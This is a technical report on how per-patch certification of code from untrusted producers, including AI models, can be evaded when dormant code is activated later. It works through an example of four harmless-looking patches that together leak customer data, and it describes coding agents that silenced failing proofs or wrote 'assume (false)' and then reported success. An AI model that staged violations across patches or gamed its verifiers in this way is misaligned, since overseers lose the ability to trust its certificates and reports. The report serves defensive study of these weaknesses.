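# Dormant code and deferred activation in per-patch certification

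## Patches, certificates and untrusted code producers

In per-patch certification, programmers or code-writing programs submit changes to a body of software one at a time, and a certifier accepts each change only on evidence that it obeys a stated rule. Dormant code is code in the software that doesn't run, for instance because nothing calls it or because a setting keeps it off. A certifier who judges each change separately can approve dormant code, and a later change that looks just as harmless can activate that code and break the rule.

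A codebase is the complete source of a program, often millions of lines, together with its configuration files. A patch is one submitted change to the codebase. Many teams handle patches as pull requests, which let people comment on a change before it is merged. The code producer writes and submits the patch. The certifier, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, decides whether to accept it under a safety policy, which states what the running system may do. A certificate is checkable evidence that code obeys the policy, such as a proof, the output of an analysis tool or a signed audit. The code producer here is an AI model that the certifier does not trust. Researchers have written little about dormant code in exactly this setting, but they have studied certificates from untrusted producers since the 1990s.

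### Proof-carrying code

The starting problem came from operating systems, where applications sometimes run a little of their own code inside the kernel, the core of the system, because it is faster there. A typical example is a packet filter, which selects the few network packets that an application needs. Bad code in the kernel can corrupt the whole machine, and there is no reason to assume that the application's code is safe. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the application send a formal proof of safety along with the code. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gave the general scheme. The code consumer publishes a safety policy. The producer writes the code, proves that it obeys the policy and sends both the code and the proof. The consumer runs a small checker over the package, and if the proof is valid, it can run the code any number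 of times without further checks.

Necula and Lee's own small example shows the mechanics. A kernel keeps a table with one entry per process. Each entry has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A process may read both words of its own entry, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel promises to call the process's code with the address of the right entry in a register, r. Write rd(a) for "address a is safe to read" and wr(a) for "address a is safe to write". Slightly simplified, the promise is this precondition:

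rd(r) ∧ rd(r + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r + 8))

A mechanical procedure then goes through the submitted code from the last instruction to the first and collects what has to be true for it to run safely. A read from address a contributes rd(a), a write contributes wr(a), and a branch contributes one condition for each side. Take code that reads the tag, stops if it is zero and otherwise writes the data word. The procedure yields:

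rd(r) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r + 8))

This condition follows from the precondition, so the producer can prove it. If the code writes without checking the tag, the condition is just wr(r + 8), which does not follow from the precondition, so no valid proof exists and the kernel rejects the code. The consumer computes the condition itself so that a producer cannot get code accepted by proving an easier statement.

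Two features of this logic matter for dormant code. First, the proof holds for every call that meets the precondition, and the consumer must ensure that each call does. Second, the proof is trivial for any branch that the precondition rules out, because an if-then statement with an impossible condition is true whatever its conclusion.

The consumer has to trust only its own checker and policy. Necula estimated that the core of a naive checker would take a couple of pages of code. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, either the checker rejects it or the code still obeys the policy. The familiar alternative is a cryptographic signature, which ties code to a person or a compiler. Necula thought this weak, since trusted people also make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. Checking a packet filter took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was needed only once. The filters then ran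 ten times faster than equivalents in the interpreted language of the standard Berkeley Packet Filter.

Later work allowed other forms of certificate. In a variant called abstraction-carrying code, the certificate is a summary of the program's possible behaviour. An automatic analyser may need many passes over the program to compute the summary, but the consumer can confirm it in one, and so only has to check a result rather than prove it (Albert, Arenas and colleagues, 2010, *Certificate Size Reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code*). *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) makes the related point that verifying the consumer's checker is enough, so the compiler that produced the code and the proof can stay unverified.

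Writing the proofs was the hard part. Necula and Lee named automating this step as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use, and for most software it remained one for decades. AI has now reduced the human effort this takes. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, a 2026 experience report, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote the correctness proof for one transformation in the CertiCoq compiler. The human authors gave high-level guidance and seldom had to help with the reasoning.

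### An AI model as the producer

Necula's code producer was an unknown party on a network. An AI model can fill the same role, and it may write the proof as well as the code. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) assumes that any agent may be wrong or may game its objective. The design must hold even if an agent behaves like an adversary rewarded for every pass, though Philipp does not assume that agents target a particular victim.

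Such an agent can get a pass it has not earned by weakening the specification (the formal statement of what the code should do) until it is trivial, editing the tests, exploiting a bug in the checker, or reporting a success that no check supports. Some of this has already happened. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that silenced failing proof steps by adding an assumption and then reported success, and an academic project in which a model learned to write "assume (false)". That line makes the verifier assume something false, from which it can prove anything.

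In Philipp's own system, AI agents write all the code and proofs, and no human reads either. Humans review the specifications, after which the environment blocks implementing agents from editing them. A separate agent reruns every check from a clean start. When Philipp planted defects to test these defences, the formally verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforce the surrounding process had six gaps that needed repair. The project also found soundness defects, which let false results pass as true, in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. A passing proof therefore shows only that a particular checker accepted it, and a certifier dealing with an AI producer has to assess how reliable that checker is.

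Even a sound checker does not establish that the policy is right. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, extends the proof-carrying idea from code to the actions of AI agents, such as approving an invoice or deploying software. He wants people to trust an action because of its evidence, never because of its origin, but adds that such a certificate does not show that the specification was right.

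That gap is wide when the AI model writes the specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write formal specifications for 500 real software issues, and only 56% passed an audit. The faulty specifications usually constrained only part of the required behaviour, so unwanted behaviour could sit in the part left unconstrained. In Necula's scheme the consumer writes the policy, and there is even more reason to keep it that way when the producer is an AI.

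### Why certification goes patch by patch

Necula's packet filters arrived as complete programs, but most software grows by small changes, and code review is a convenient time to check each one. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that bug reports from automatic analysis were most useful when developers received them during code review. In one case, developers fixed 70% of the problems reported during review and none of those sent to them as a separate list outside their normal work.

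That describes human habits, which an AI producer may not share. The more durable reason is the amount of proof required, because proving something about a patch can mean proving something about every function it calls, then every function those call, and so on. Ma and colleagues found this infeasible even though the patches in their main set average two functions and 14 lines. They modelled only the new or changed code and wrote down assumptions about the unchanged functions it calls, then tested those assumptions by running the real functions on many inputs. The result is close to a diff-scoped certificate, which covers the changed lines and their immediate behaviour and takes the rest of the codebase as given.

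Even so, such certificates are worth having, because a proof covers every input that the specification admits, while tests check only a sample. Claude Opus 4.8, working unaided, produced patches that passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues. Ma and colleagues then had adversarial AI auditors search for inputs on which the passing patches went wrong, and the share that survived fell to 58.2%. When the researchers gave the model a correct formal specification and required a proof, its patches passed both the proof and the tests on about 94% of issues.

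The volume of AI-written code adds pressure to automate the decision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written work. The rise may not all be due to AI, since the main estimate of the effect of developers' own AI use is a factor of about 1.5.

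The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests at the company | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no more bug fixes than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence about dormant code. Such code causes no failures until it runs, so nobody has cause to reverse it, and the two weeks may end long before anything activates it.

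This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target, and other organisations have not gone as far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers, and finds traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. Human review declined with automation there too. Human reviewers looked at roughly 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, but at fewer than 30% of those from contributors classed as "fleet operators", down from about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use. A certificate that a machine can check in seconds is an obvious way to fill this gap, but how well it does so depends on what it covers.

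### Notation and a running example

*Some Issues on Incremental Abstraction-Carrying Code*, by Albert, Arenas and Puebla, considers a consumer who has already validated a program, now receives untrusted updates to it, and wants to avoid rechecking everything each time. In the paper's notation, P is the program, U is an update, and P ⊕ U is the program after the update is applied, much as the Unix `patch` command would apply it. An update may add, delete or replace code. The notation only identifies which program is meant; how to issue certificates for updates is a separate question.

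In an invented example, a service stores customer records, and its safety policy says that no record may leave the service with private details still in it. Four changes arrive over several months. One of them uses a feature flag, a setting that turns a branch of the code on or off without changing the code.

| Change | What it does | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adds a helper function that sends a record without redacting it. Nothing calls the helper. | An engineer plans to move records between two internal databases. |
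| B | Lets the service connect to any outside address. | The list of payment firms it must reach keeps growing. |
| C | Adds a call to the helper, behind a flag that is off. | A team wants to merge a half-finished export feature early. |
| D | Edits the configuration to turn the flag on. | The export feature is due to launch. |

Let P₀ be the service before these patches, and let P₁ = P₀ ⊕ A, P₂ = P₁ ⊕ B, P₃ = P₂ ⊕ C and P₄ = P₃ ⊕ D. If P₀ obeys the policy, so do P₁, P₂ and P₃, as long as the flag stays off. In P₄ the call runs, the helper sends a record that still contains the private details, and the service can send it anywhere. A, B and C are setup changes, and D is the activating change. Each setup change is harmless when it arrives but supplies one part of the later violation.

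Four people who never spoke to one another could have written these patches innocently, each for the reason in the table, and customer data would still leak. A single AI model could also submit the same four patches, with the same explanations, in order to cause the leak. A certifier who reads only the patches cannot tell these cases apart. Under the untrusted-producer assumption, the certifier does not need to, because the policy concerns what the service does with records, regardless of motive. D is the smallest of the four patches and contains no code. If the company keeps its settings outside the codebase, D may never reach the certifier.

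## What counts as dormant code

Change A in the running example adds a helper function that nothing calls. Most programmers would call the helper dead code, but standards and coding rules disagree about what that term covers. They were written mainly with mistakes in mind, and some define it by what the programmer intended. A certifier who does not trust the programmer needs a definition that depends only on what the system can do.

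### Definitions in use

Aviation distinguishes dead code, which results from a design error, from deactivated code, which is there by design. *Proposed revision of “6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code”* (Keaton, 2010) quotes the definitions from DO-178B, the airborne software standard that certification authorities have used since 1992. Its successor, DO-178C, appeared in 2011. Under the DO-178B definitions, dead code is executable code or data that the system cannot run or use in an operational configuration and that traces to no requirement. Some deactivated code should never run, such as a leftover part of a reused component. Other deactivated code runs only in certain configurations, for example when a hardware pin or a software option enables it.

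DO-178C kept this distinction and put more weight on intent. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that deactivated code must trace to requirements and that developers must design a mechanism to prevent it from running by accident. The revision also introduced the term "extraneous code" for any code or data that results from an error, whether or not it can run. Dead code is extraneous code that is in the executable program but cannot run. Applicants evidently found the older terms hard to apply. According to the *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, wrote for its own engineers, the new glossary lists exceptions "often mistaken for dead code" and corrects "numerous misconceptions" about deactivated code.

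The helper in change A is dead code if no requirement covers it, but deactivated code if someone has written a requirement to move records between internal databases. An untrusted producer that writes both the requirements and the code can therefore choose the category. This matters because, as Pothon notes, DO-178C allows lighter verification of deactivated code that nobody intends to run in any configuration. Lighter verification is sensible if that intention is sincere, but an untrusted producer's stated intention is a promise about future patches, which the certifier cannot check by reading the code. Tracing code to requirements still has some value because it gives the certifier a stated reason to question.

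NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software*, a topic in its software engineering handbook, treats dead and dormant code as fundamentally the same. It covers code that never runs, branches that cannot run under the current configuration, configuration items that nothing uses, and code that runs but whose result nothing uses. This is close to what a patch certifier needs, because it includes settings and doesn't depend on intent. But it groups code whose result is unused with code that doesn't run, and a tester can observe only the first kind running. NASA is also concerned with accidental problems, namely higher maintenance costs, inefficiency, instability and unexpected results. One of its suggestions is to identify dead code through comments, but an untrusted producer would write those comments itself.

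Keaton's draft for an ISO working group on vulnerabilities in programming languages gives two reasons why code may be unable to run. Either no chain of calls leads to it, or the chain exists but depends on a condition that can never hold, such as a variable being non-zero just after the program has set it to zero. The draft also covers code that runs although people believe it is dead. Keaton advises developers to justify any dead code they find, "if only to themselves". This is decent advice for an honest developer, but a certifier can't check a justification that the developer keeps private.

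CERT C is a set of secure-coding rules from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. An older rule, *Detect and remove dead code*, treated code that never runs as a sign of a logic error. In 2014 the institute merged it into *Detect and remove code that has no effect or is never executed*. The current rule rates the problem as low in severity and unlikely to cause harm. It exempts unused functions that a library offers to other programs, and code that a build switch leaves out, because another application or platform might need them later. This exemption is reasonable for honest programmers, but possible later use is the source of the risk for a certifier.

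MISRA C, another set of rules for the C language, uses the words differently again. AdaCore's *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code* explains that in MISRA C, "unreachable" code cannot run, while "dead" code runs without affecting what the program does. Programmers traditionally called the first kind dead and the second useless.

| Text | Cannot run, by mistake | Kept on purpose, not running now | Runs without effect |
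|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | dead | deactivated | extraneous, if it results from an error |
| NASA | dead | dead | dead |
| ISO draft by Keaton | dead | deactivated | no term |
| CERT C | dead or unreachable | dead or unreachable, with exceptions | dead or unreachable |
| MISRA C | unreachable | unreachable, if it cannot run | dead |

### A definition by behaviour

In this report, dormant code is code that is present in the system but that no execution reaches under the current entry points, callers, settings and permissions. This definition combines NASA's reference to the current configuration with the call paths in Keaton's draft, and adds permissions, because none of the texts above has quite the definition that a certifier of patches needs. An entry point is a place where execution can enter the program from outside, such as a web address that a service answers or a command that it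 accepts.

Write P for the program, including the libraries it uses, E for its entry points, S for its settings and G for the permissions it holds. Let R(P, E, S, G) be all the code that runs in at least one possible execution, whatever inputs arrive and whatever failures the certifier has to allow for. A piece of code c in P is dormant if

c ∉ R(P, E, S, G)

A change activates c if c is outside this set before the change and inside it afterwards. P includes the calls, so callers need no symbol of their own. For patch certification, P has to be the codebase, not just the program that ships. Some compilers leave dead code out of the executable, but as NASA points out, it remains in the codebase, where a later patch can call it.

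The definition covers every input but only one combination of settings. Inputs reach the running program from users and other systems, while its operators choose the settings. A certifier can treat a setting as fixed only if nobody can change it without the certifier's approval. Suppose the company's staff can turn on the export flag from a dashboard. The certifier then has no reason to expect the helper in P₃ to stay dormant, even though it is dormant now.

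Each of the four conditions can change while the dormant code stays the same. A new entry point may be a web address or another program that starts to use the library. An old entry point may also have stayed in place unnoticed. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* gives the example of test commands that inject memory errors so that engineers can check that flight software handles them correctly. The mission does not need that code after testing, but the code is dormant only if the flight system no longer accepts the commands.

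A function can have a caller and still be dormant, because the caller may itself be dormant. Qt's *Dead Code*, a page in a software vendor's manual, has a separate category for these routines, which other routines may call although nothing ever starts the chain of calls. A function can also have a caller that its developer doesn't know about. Many languages allow several functions to share a name, and the compiler picks the one that best fits the arguments. Keaton warns that a function its developer thinks of as unused may be the best match for an existing call. Such a function has a caller as soon as it enters the codebase, even though no line of the patch calls it.

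Settings include feature flags, configuration files and build options. They often go through a different approval process from code, or none. In aviation, DO-178C has separate verification objectives for configuration tables that developers can change without verifying the executable code again, as Pothon describes.

Permissions usually block an operation rather than a call. Before change B, the service could connect to only a few approved addresses. If the helper had run then and tried to reach any other address, the system would have refused the connection. The code that attempts the connection is live, but the code that sends the record over an open connection is dormant until change B makes it reachable without modifying it.

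Code can also stay dormant while the reason changes. In P₁ the helper is dormant because nothing calls it. In P₃ it has a caller, and only the flag keeps it from running. A finding of dormancy is therefore much more useful if it includes the reason. A certifier who wrote only "dormant" when change A arrived would still be right in P₃, but one who wrote "dormant because it has no caller" would know that change C had removed that reason.

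The certifier also has to establish dormancy independently, just as the consumer in Necula's scheme computes the safety condition itself. AdaCore notes that static analysis, which examines code without running it, finds only simple cases of unreachable code, and that engineers usually have to look for code that their tests never ran. Test results are not enough to establish dormancy, however, because the tests may have missed code that is reachable. The definition also assumes that the program runs as written, but an intruder who exploits a memory error may be able to jump straight into code that has no caller, which is one of the dangers Keaton lists.

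Live code can also become dormant, and sometimes that alone breaks a safety policy. CVE-2014-1266, a flaw that Apple fixed in 2014, came from a stray "goto" instruction in the code that sets up encrypted connections. The line looked as if it belonged to the condition above it, but it ran every time and jumped past the call that should have verified a signature. The verification code was still present and correct, but on that path it had become what CMU SEI calls dead code. Certifiers should therefore look for safety checks that a patch makes dormant as well as dormant code that it activates.

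### Hard cases

A public library function that nothing inside the library calls can be live or dormant, depending on what the certificate covers. If it covers the library, every public function is an entry point, so the function is live and must obey the policy for every call that its documented conditions allow. If it covers an application that includes the library but never uses the function, the function is dormant. NASA gives the example of an operating system's functions for semaphores, which coordinate tasks that run at the same time. A mission that needs no semaphores never runs them. Once a patch adds a call to a dormant function, the application's existing certificate can no longer be relied on for that function.

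An error handler that runs once in ten years is live if some input or plausible failure can trigger it. A handler for a full disk is an obvious example. CMU SEI gives a less obvious one, a default branch in C code that already has a branch for each of the colours red, green and blue. The default branch can still run because C allows a program to store the number 123 in a colour variable. Code that responds only to a hardware fault is also live, provided the certifier treats the fault as possible.

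Dormant code is not necessarily suspicious, since some of it consists of error checks that protect the system against future changes. NASA describes a function that validates its parameters in a system where no caller ever passes an invalid one. The code that handles an invalid parameter cannot run under the current callers, but deleting it would make the system more fragile because the next patch may add a caller that does pass one.

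Plug-ins are hard to classify because the program finds them by name at run time. No source code calls them directly, so a tool that follows only calls fixed at compile time will report them as unused. Whether a plug-in is live depends on which names the program can receive. A plug-in listed in the current configuration is live. One that is in the plug-in folder but not named in any configuration is dormant, and adding a line of configuration can activate it. If users can supply the name, every plug-in the program can load is live, even if nobody has ever requested it.

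Code behind a flag that is off by default is dormant only in installations that leave the flag off, so the certifier needs to know which customers have turned it on. A certifier who approves one codebase for all customers has to count the code as live as soon as any of them turns the flag on.

An unused permission is not dormant code because it is not code, although NASA would include it if it were an unused configuration item. It can still be a setup change, as change B is. The claim that nobody uses the permission also needs checking, because existing code may already be trying the operation and failing. That code would start to succeed once the permission is granted, which would make change B an activating change even though everyone involved thinks of it as preparation for later.

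That leaves code whose result the program computes and then discards. CMU SEI's *Detect and remove unused values* gives the example of a program that stores a function's result in a variable, then overwrites it or returns without using it. This code runs, so it is live, and a certifier can test it like any other. It may have effects that aren't obvious from the source. CMU SEI mentions an apparently pointless read from memory, which matters if the address belongs to a hardware device. A later patch can also make use of the discarded value. Suppose one patch builds an unredacted copy of a customer record and throws it away, and a later patch writes that copy to a log that outsiders can read. The earlier patch is a setup change although it contains no dormant code, and the later one gives a visible effect to a computation that has been running for months. A search for code that never runs would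 miss such cases. As AdaCore explains, the analysis has to link each statement to its effect on the program's visible behaviour.

### Logic bombs and clashing patches

A logic bomb is malicious code that runs a harmful payload when a trigger occurs, such as a particular date. The trigger check and the payload typically arrive in one patch. The payload may not run for years, but it is live from the start because the date is an input and one possible date activates it. A proof that covers all inputs must cover that date, so if the policy forbids what the payload does, no valid proof exists and the certifier can reject the patch when it arrives. Ordinary tests would probably miss the payload unless they ran with the right date.

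Dormant code becomes active only after somebody changes the system, not through the passage of time or an unusual input. The certifier therefore has a second chance to prevent the violation, as long as the activating change comes up for approval. Dormant code may also be entirely innocent, whereas the term "logic bomb" implies malice.

Two patches can also conflict without any dormant code. Suppose a service P redacts customer records twice, once when it reads them from the database and again before it sends them. Patch U removes the redaction on sending because the other step makes it redundant. Patch V, which another producer writes at the same time, removes the redaction on reading for the same reason. P ⊕ U and P ⊕ V both satisfy the policy, but P ⊕ U ⊕ V violates it by sending private details.

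All the code that causes this leak was running before either patch arrived, and the leak begins as soon as the service runs with both. Each certificate was correct for a program with only one of the patches. The certifier can find the leak by checking V again after U is merged, provided the check covers both redaction steps. Changes A to D, by contrast, arrive one after another, and the certifier judges each against a codebase that already contains the earlier ones, so an out-of-date codebase cannot explain why the certifier approves them.

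## How valid certificates can add up to a violation

The certifier can approve changes A to C correctly and still end up with a system that leaks customer records. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Each certificate is true of what the certifier examined.
2. What the certifier examined leaves out some of the code, settings or permissions of the resulting system.
3. The safety policy concerns the running system.
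4. The activating change gets no certificate, or gets one that covers only the change itself.

The system can therefore violate the policy even though every certificate remains valid. The premises imply only that no step in the process is guaranteed to detect a violation, not that one is likely.

Some notation shows why there is no contradiction. Write Safe(P, s) for the claim that no execution of program P under settings s breaks the policy. Before change D, the most that the certifier can have established is

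Safe(P₁, off), Safe(P₂, off) and Safe(P₃, off)

where "off" is the position of the export flag. Change D leaves the code of P₃ alone and turns the flag on, so the policy now requires Safe(P₃, on). None of the earlier claims implies this, and in the example it is false. The earlier claims remain true, but they describe a system that the company no longer runs.

### The premises applied to changes A to D

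Premise 1 holds for change A because nothing calls the helper, so the certifier can truthfully certify that the patch adds no behaviour. A stricter certifier might check whether the helper would obey the policy for every possible call, and A would then fail. The producer could then add a contract, a condition that every caller has to meet, allowing callers to send records only to internal databases. A would pass, and the caller in change C would have to meet the contract. But if the certifier analyses C with the flag fixed at "off", the call can't run, and the proof that it meets the contract is trivial. The contract helps only if the certifier also analyses C with the flag on.

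The premise holds for change B too. No code that runs at that point sends an unredacted record, so adding permitted addresses to the list does no harm. Premise 1 can fail in practice because proof checkers have bugs, as Philipp found. But a better checker would not refute this argument, because it already assumes that the certificates are true.

Premise 2 holds for a different reason with each change. The certificate for A leaves out future callers, the one for B leaves out code that will use the new addresses, and the one for C leaves out the case where the flag is on. By the time C arrives, the helper, the permission and the call are all in the codebase, but a certifier who examined every line would still correctly find P₃ safe with the flag off. So in this example, examining more code is not enough unless the certifier also examines more settings.

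Premise 3 follows from the wording of the policy, which restricts what leaves the service. The company could have written a rule about the code instead, for example that no function may pass an unredacted record to the network. Change A would break that rule even if nothing called the helper. But the rule would also forbid the harmless transfer between internal databases that the engineer had in mind.

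Premise 4 holds if nobody certifies D, or if the certifier only confirms that the configuration file is well formed and that the flag exists. D is the activating change only because it comes last. If the team had turned on the flag first, and the export had been set to go to an address that only B permits, B would have been the activating change, and a certifier who watches only the flags would have missed it.

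The remedies differ in which part of the argument they attack.

| Part of the argument | Remedy | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | None, since better checkers only make it more secure | A, B and C still pass |
| Premise 2 | Certificates for the whole codebase under every flag setting | The certifier rejects C |
| Premise 3 | Rules about the code itself, such as a ban on functions without callers | The certifier rejects A |
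| Premise 4 | A new check of the resulting system at every activation | The certifier rejects D |
| The conclusion | Run-time limits | The system blocks the record on its way out |
| The conclusion | Expiry dates and revocation | The approval of A lapses, or the certifier withdraws it, before D |

Making one premise false blocks this argument, but it doesn't prove that the system is safe. For example, a ban on functions without callers would not stop a producer from submitting the helper and its caller in one patch, with the caller disabled by a flag.

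### Outages with the same structure

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes an accident that closely fits the argument. The company's security program, the Falcon sensor, runs in the Windows kernel and compares activity on the computer with detection rules. The rules arrive separately as data files, so the company can respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code.

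In February 2024 the company released a sensor version with a new type of rule. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Testing didn't reveal the mismatch, because every test rule accepted any value in field 21. The company also puts each Windows release through Microsoft's certification programme, which tests the sensor with the data files current at the time. The first rules sent to customers accepted any value in field 21 as well.

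On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. A validator had passed the rule after checking it against the definition, which specified 21 inputs. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and the computer crashed.

The certification covered the sensor with the earlier data files, and the validator's result covered the new file and the definition. Neither covered the new file together with the sensor's code. The accident fits the premises better than the definition of dormant code, because the instructions that read the fields had been running all along and only the read past the end of the list was new. CrowdStrike has since added a comparison of the field counts when it builds the sensor, a test of every new rule, and a run-time check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. These correspond to premise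 2, premise 4 and the conclusion, respectively.

A Google Cloud outage in June 2025 is a simpler case and did involve dormant code. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, engineers added a feature to Service Control on 29 May and released it region by region, a standard way to catch faults before they reach everyone. The faulty code ran only on a particular kind of policy data, which no region had, so the gradual release never tested it. On 12 June somebody inserted policy data with blank fields, the code ran for the first time, and Service Control went into a crash loop.

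ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the outage affected OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare, among others. Google told customers that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. Its engineers use flags to turn on a feature in internal projects first, so that the code runs somewhere safe before it runs everywhere. In the running example, the flag hides the leak because nobody tests the system with the flag on.

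A related case from aviation is MCAS, the flight-control function at the centre of the Boeing 737 MAX investigations. Bellamy (2019) describes an international panel's review of the aircraft's certification. MCAS used a lookup table with high-speed values, and Boeing added low-speed values during flight testing. The panel concluded that worst-case failures had been inadequately evaluated. New data in a table can thus extend what a function does in service, and an evaluation of the earlier table doesn't cover the extension.

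### Accident, negligence and intent

A violation is an accident if nobody wanted it and everyone took reasonable care. It is negligent if somebody failed to take such care, and intentional if somebody aimed to cause it. The four premises are about certificates, a system and a policy, not anyone's state of mind, so the argument applies to all three kinds of violation.

Good engineering can still introduce vulnerabilities by accident. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied 6,464 catalogued Linux kernel vulnerabilities in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*. They also read 23 large commits (changes recorded in the project's history) linked to vulnerabilities. Many of the commits that introduced vulnerabilities were complex, well-reviewed work, and the defect may have built up over several revisions. A certifier who looks for careless patches would probably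 approve many of these commits.

Negligence at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, led its automated system to send millions of erroneous orders to the market on 1 August 2012. Feldman's summary of the legal case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that a technician failed to copy new code to one of the servers and that nobody else checked. The old code on that server had once stopped sending orders when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the feature that did this and never retested the old code.

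Knight lost over $460 million, according to an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, as quoted by Courthouse News. The rule Knight broke requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit such risks, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone wanted the orders sent. The SEC (2013) found both the safeguards and Knight's reviews of them inadequate, and Knight paid $12 million to settle.

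These categories fit AI producers less well. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was. Across 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code nearby was insecure. Nobody attacked the agents or asked for insecure code. Warnings about security reduced the copying of insecure code but did not stop it.

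When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This shows only that a separate review can find flaws the same model has just written, whereas for a human engineer it might suggest negligence, since the engineer could have found the mistake by looking. A certifier can use such reviews without settling what the model knew when it wrote the code.

Sun and colleagues also ran 96 tasks in which the agent wrote a new application next to existing ones that it did not need to use. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of correct and secure results was 3.4% lower on average than when there were none. The effect is small, but it suggests that insecure code can do harm even if nothing calls it, because an agent may copy it. It is plausible that the same holds for dormant code, though the experiment did not test this. If so, the helper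 in change A could lead to a leak even if it is never called.

Motive matters for estimating how often violations will occur. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, tested whether patches that work separately fail when combined. In 834 runs on 417 pairs of tasks from the history of Django, a web framework, they found one failure. When they deliberately made one patch change a function that the other relied on, 105 of 108 runs failed.

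The low figure comes from tasks whose original patches had already been reviewed, and the high one from tasks built to fail, so neither estimates the rate in ordinary work. Both also concern patches written in parallel, which A to D were not. Still, the low figure is a reason not to assume that harmless-looking patches often combine badly by chance. It puts no limit on how often an AI model could deliberately cause a violation.

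### CrossCommitVuln-Bench

*CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that real vulnerabilities can arrive in harmless-looking pieces. It contains 15 vulnerabilities in Python projects, each with the commits that together introduced it.

Majumdar started with 1,200 high- or critical-severity security advisories for Python packages. Of these, 696 had a fix that could be found on GitHub, and 80 of those fixes changed at least two Python files. For the 30 most promising, Majumdar ran `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, on the lines the fix had modified. In 23 of the 30, the lines came from more than one commit.

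Majumdar then investigated 21 candidates by hand, reading the fix and the full text of each earlier commit. A vulnerability stayed in the dataset if it met five conditions:

- At least two commits introduced it.
- Each commit was a plausible, legitimate change.
- The combination was exploitable, with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10.
- The project's full history was public.
- Other researchers could reconstruct the vulnerable version.

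Six candidates failed. Four had been vulnerable from a single commit, and two had a commit that was visibly dangerous by itself.

The remaining 15 had an average of 3.1 contributing commits. The first and last of these commits were between 21 and 1,342 days apart, with a median of 58 days and a mean of 245, so a reviewer of the last commit might have had to connect it with code someone else wrote years earlier.

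Majumdar ran two free scanning tools, Semgrep and Bandit, which look mainly for known dangerous patterns. Both tools scanned each contributing commit separately, and also the full codebase just before the fix, when every piece was present.

| Scan | Vulnerabilities with a relevant alert |
|---|---|
| Each commit separately | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Whole codebase before the fix | 4 of 15 (27%) |

Even the two successes in the first test were poor. In one, the tool flagged a dangerous function in commits titled as security fixes, so Majumdar expects developers to dismiss the alert. In the other, it found a secret key written into the code but missed the main problem, that more than 200 entry points did not check who was calling. Excluding this second alert lowers the total to 1 in the first test and 3 in the whole-codebase test, where it also counts.

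More surprisingly, the tools missed 11 vulnerabilities even when given all the code. Majumdar attributes this partly to projects that wrap a dangerous operation in their own function, whose name the tools don't recognise. The tools also have no rule for a missing check, because they look for dangerous code that is present. These weaknesses have little to do with the number of commits, since a tool that can't recognise a missing login check will miss it whether the code arrives in one patch or five.

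The two tests are also hard to compare because Majumdar does not say how much code the first one scanned. It checked out each contributing commit and ran both tools, possibly on only the changed files. If the tools scanned everything, their scan of the last contributing commit already covered all the pieces, and the two extra detections must have some other cause. Xia and colleagues had a similar problem at first. They had run different tests on the separate and combined patches, which produced failures that seemed to come from the combination but didn't.

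The study also had only one annotator, Majumdar, who checked the consistency of the annotations by later redoing three without looking at the first versions. It left out CodeQL, a tool that tracks data between functions and might have found more. The selection favoured fixes that touch many files and many older commits, so the 23 out of 30 does not measure how common such vulnerabilities are in general. There is no evidence that anyone planned any of the 15.

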